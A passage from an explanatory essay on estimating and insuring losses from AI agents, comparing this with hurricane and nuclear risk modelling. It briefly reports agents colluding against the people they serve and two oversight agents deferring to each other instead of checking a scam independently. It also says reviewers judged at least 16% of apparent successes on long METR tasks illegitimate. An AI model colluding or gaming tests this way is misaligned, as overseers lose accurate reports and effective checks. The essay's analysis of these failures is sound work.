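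A tester could estimate the value of a backup by staging both kinds of failure and recording how long the company takes to notice and how much harm the agent does in the meantime. Insurers could also record which models and cloud services their customers use, as they already record the locations of houses. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this yet.

### Failures between agents

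Agents from different companies increasingly deal with one another, and some failures arise only from their interaction. An event set can't include these failures if testers run each agent alone. Trout and colleagues describe three types, in which agents fail to coordinate, work toward conflicting goals, or cooperate against the interests of the people they serve. In one study, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the security of the system they were supposed to oversee.

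The larger worry is a chain reaction, which the loss model in *Dark Speculation* leaves out. In a stock market crash, falling prices can trigger automatic sales that push prices down further. Agents that buy, sell or approve payments could cause similar chain reactions.

The number of tests grows quickly when agents have to be tested in combination. A hundred agents need 100 tests individually, 4,950 for every pair, and 161,700 for every group of three. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study failures caused by interactions between agents full-time. They suggest automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, that would slow or isolate groups of agents behaving abnormally. A breaker could limit the loss from a chain reaction that nobody had predicted, which is useful when the event set is incomplete. But somebody would have to define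 "abnormal" without stopping legitimate surges in activity, and no interaction between agents has yet caused a catastrophic loss to learn from.

### Severity without a scale or a ceiling

Seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones because magnitude measures both on the same scale. The hazard module for an agent has no such scale. Testers can grade failures from 0 to 4, but the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 3 to 4, so they can't use a trend in the grades to estimate the rate of worse failures.

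Measures of AI capability have a similar defect. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, in which tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tester who used time horizons to predict how severe an agent's failures could become would be using one uneven scale to predict values on another.

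A storm's strength also has a physical limit, set mainly by the warmth of the sea. The most harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, and companies keep expanding that access. The worst known incidents have grown accordingly since 2022, when a chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

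The lack of an upper limit on losses can matter more than any number in the model. Suppose failures that cost more than $1 million occur once a year. The table gives the average annual loss, in millions of dollars, under two assumptions about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

| Largest possible loss | Each tenfold increase is 10 times rarer | Each tenfold increase is 100 times rarer |
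|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| $10 billion | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| $1 trillion | 13.8 | 2.0 |

In the middle column, each tenfold band of losses adds $2.3 million to the average annual loss, so the average keeps growing as the ceiling rises and would be infinite without one. In the last column, raising the ceiling barely changes the average. Nobody has enough data on agents to know which column is closer to the truth.

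Even after a disaster, the size of the loss depends on what people count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from later changes in people's behavior. Some harms from AI, such as the spread of false beliefs, have no agreed price, and insurers tend to leave them out because nobody can sue over them.

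Contracts and permissions can supply some of the missing limits. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, though the harm may exceed it. Permissions can limit the harm itself, for example by capping each payment at $10,000. For harms without a price, testers can report lives lost, records affected and hours of downtime separately. They can then compare harms of the same kind, but they won't have the single total that an exceedance curve needs.

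### What testers can do that storm modelers cannot

Testers can stage a failure as many times as their budget allows. METR, for example, runs each of its tasks six times with every model. Hurricane modelers can observe a storm like Hurricane Andrew only once, and can't see what slightly different winds would have done. Testers can also change one detail, such as the wording of an instruction, and keep everything else the same. A hurricane modeler who wants to know how much a roof's slope affects damage has to compare houses that also differ in age, location and the wind they faced.

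Testers usually learn more from a new scenario, however, than from another run of an old one. In METR's results for GPT-5, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last group, six runs on one task would give about as much information about its overall success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks.

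A second advantage is that an agent's log can include every command it ran and every message it read, so an investigator can find the step where a failure began. Reviewers can also use the log to correct test scores. When reviewers examined runs on METR tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

The greatest advantage in stress-testing agents is that people can correct the faults they find. Better forecasts don't weaken a hurricane, and strengthening a million roofs takes decades. Losses from agents accumulate because many customers use the same one, but this also means that a developer who finds that the agent misreads an error message can change the model or its instructions and send the correction to every customer.

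These advantages mostly improve the vulnerability module and do little for the event set.

### Can insurers price this risk?

Insurers disagree about whether they can cover agents before they have seen many losses. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of coverage by 2030. Their main precedent is nuclear power, which insurers priced well despite having little data. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators also set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. Operators that did well got discounts on their shared insurance, and serious incidents became much rarer.

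Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) offer terrorism as a second precedent. In the autumn of 2001 people considered it uninsurable, but companies across the United States can now buy terrorism coverage.

Many insurers are doubtful about covering AI because, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute, generative AI clearly fails three of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge new risks. The maximum loss and the frequency of losses are unknown, and insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well they control them. More than 60 US insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The specialist policies that do cover AI pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement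 with authors.

Nuclear insurance is a limited precedent for insuring AI agents. Inspectors could visit a reactor that would change little for decades. Trout and colleagues estimate that a full cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for AI agents. They see the shorter cycle as an advantage because insurers will learn faster, but those lessons will also become outdated faster. Nuclear insurers also never carried the whole risk. Under US law, they cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Terrorism coverage also depends on a government guarantee. Both precedents show only that insurers can price a limited share of a catastrophic risk early.

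The optimists have the better case on ordinary losses at a single company. According to Leung and colleagues, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured customers against a decline in their AI models' accuracy since 2018. CSIS reports that Munich Re also covers a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself, which is similar to how nuclear insurers inspected plants. CSIS also thinks the lack of information can be fixed, and recommends that governments license independent organizations to check companies' AI systems.

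The two sides are closer on shared failures than their conclusions suggest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered guarantee modeled on the nuclear one. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide almost no coverage for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an AI provider that many customers depend on.
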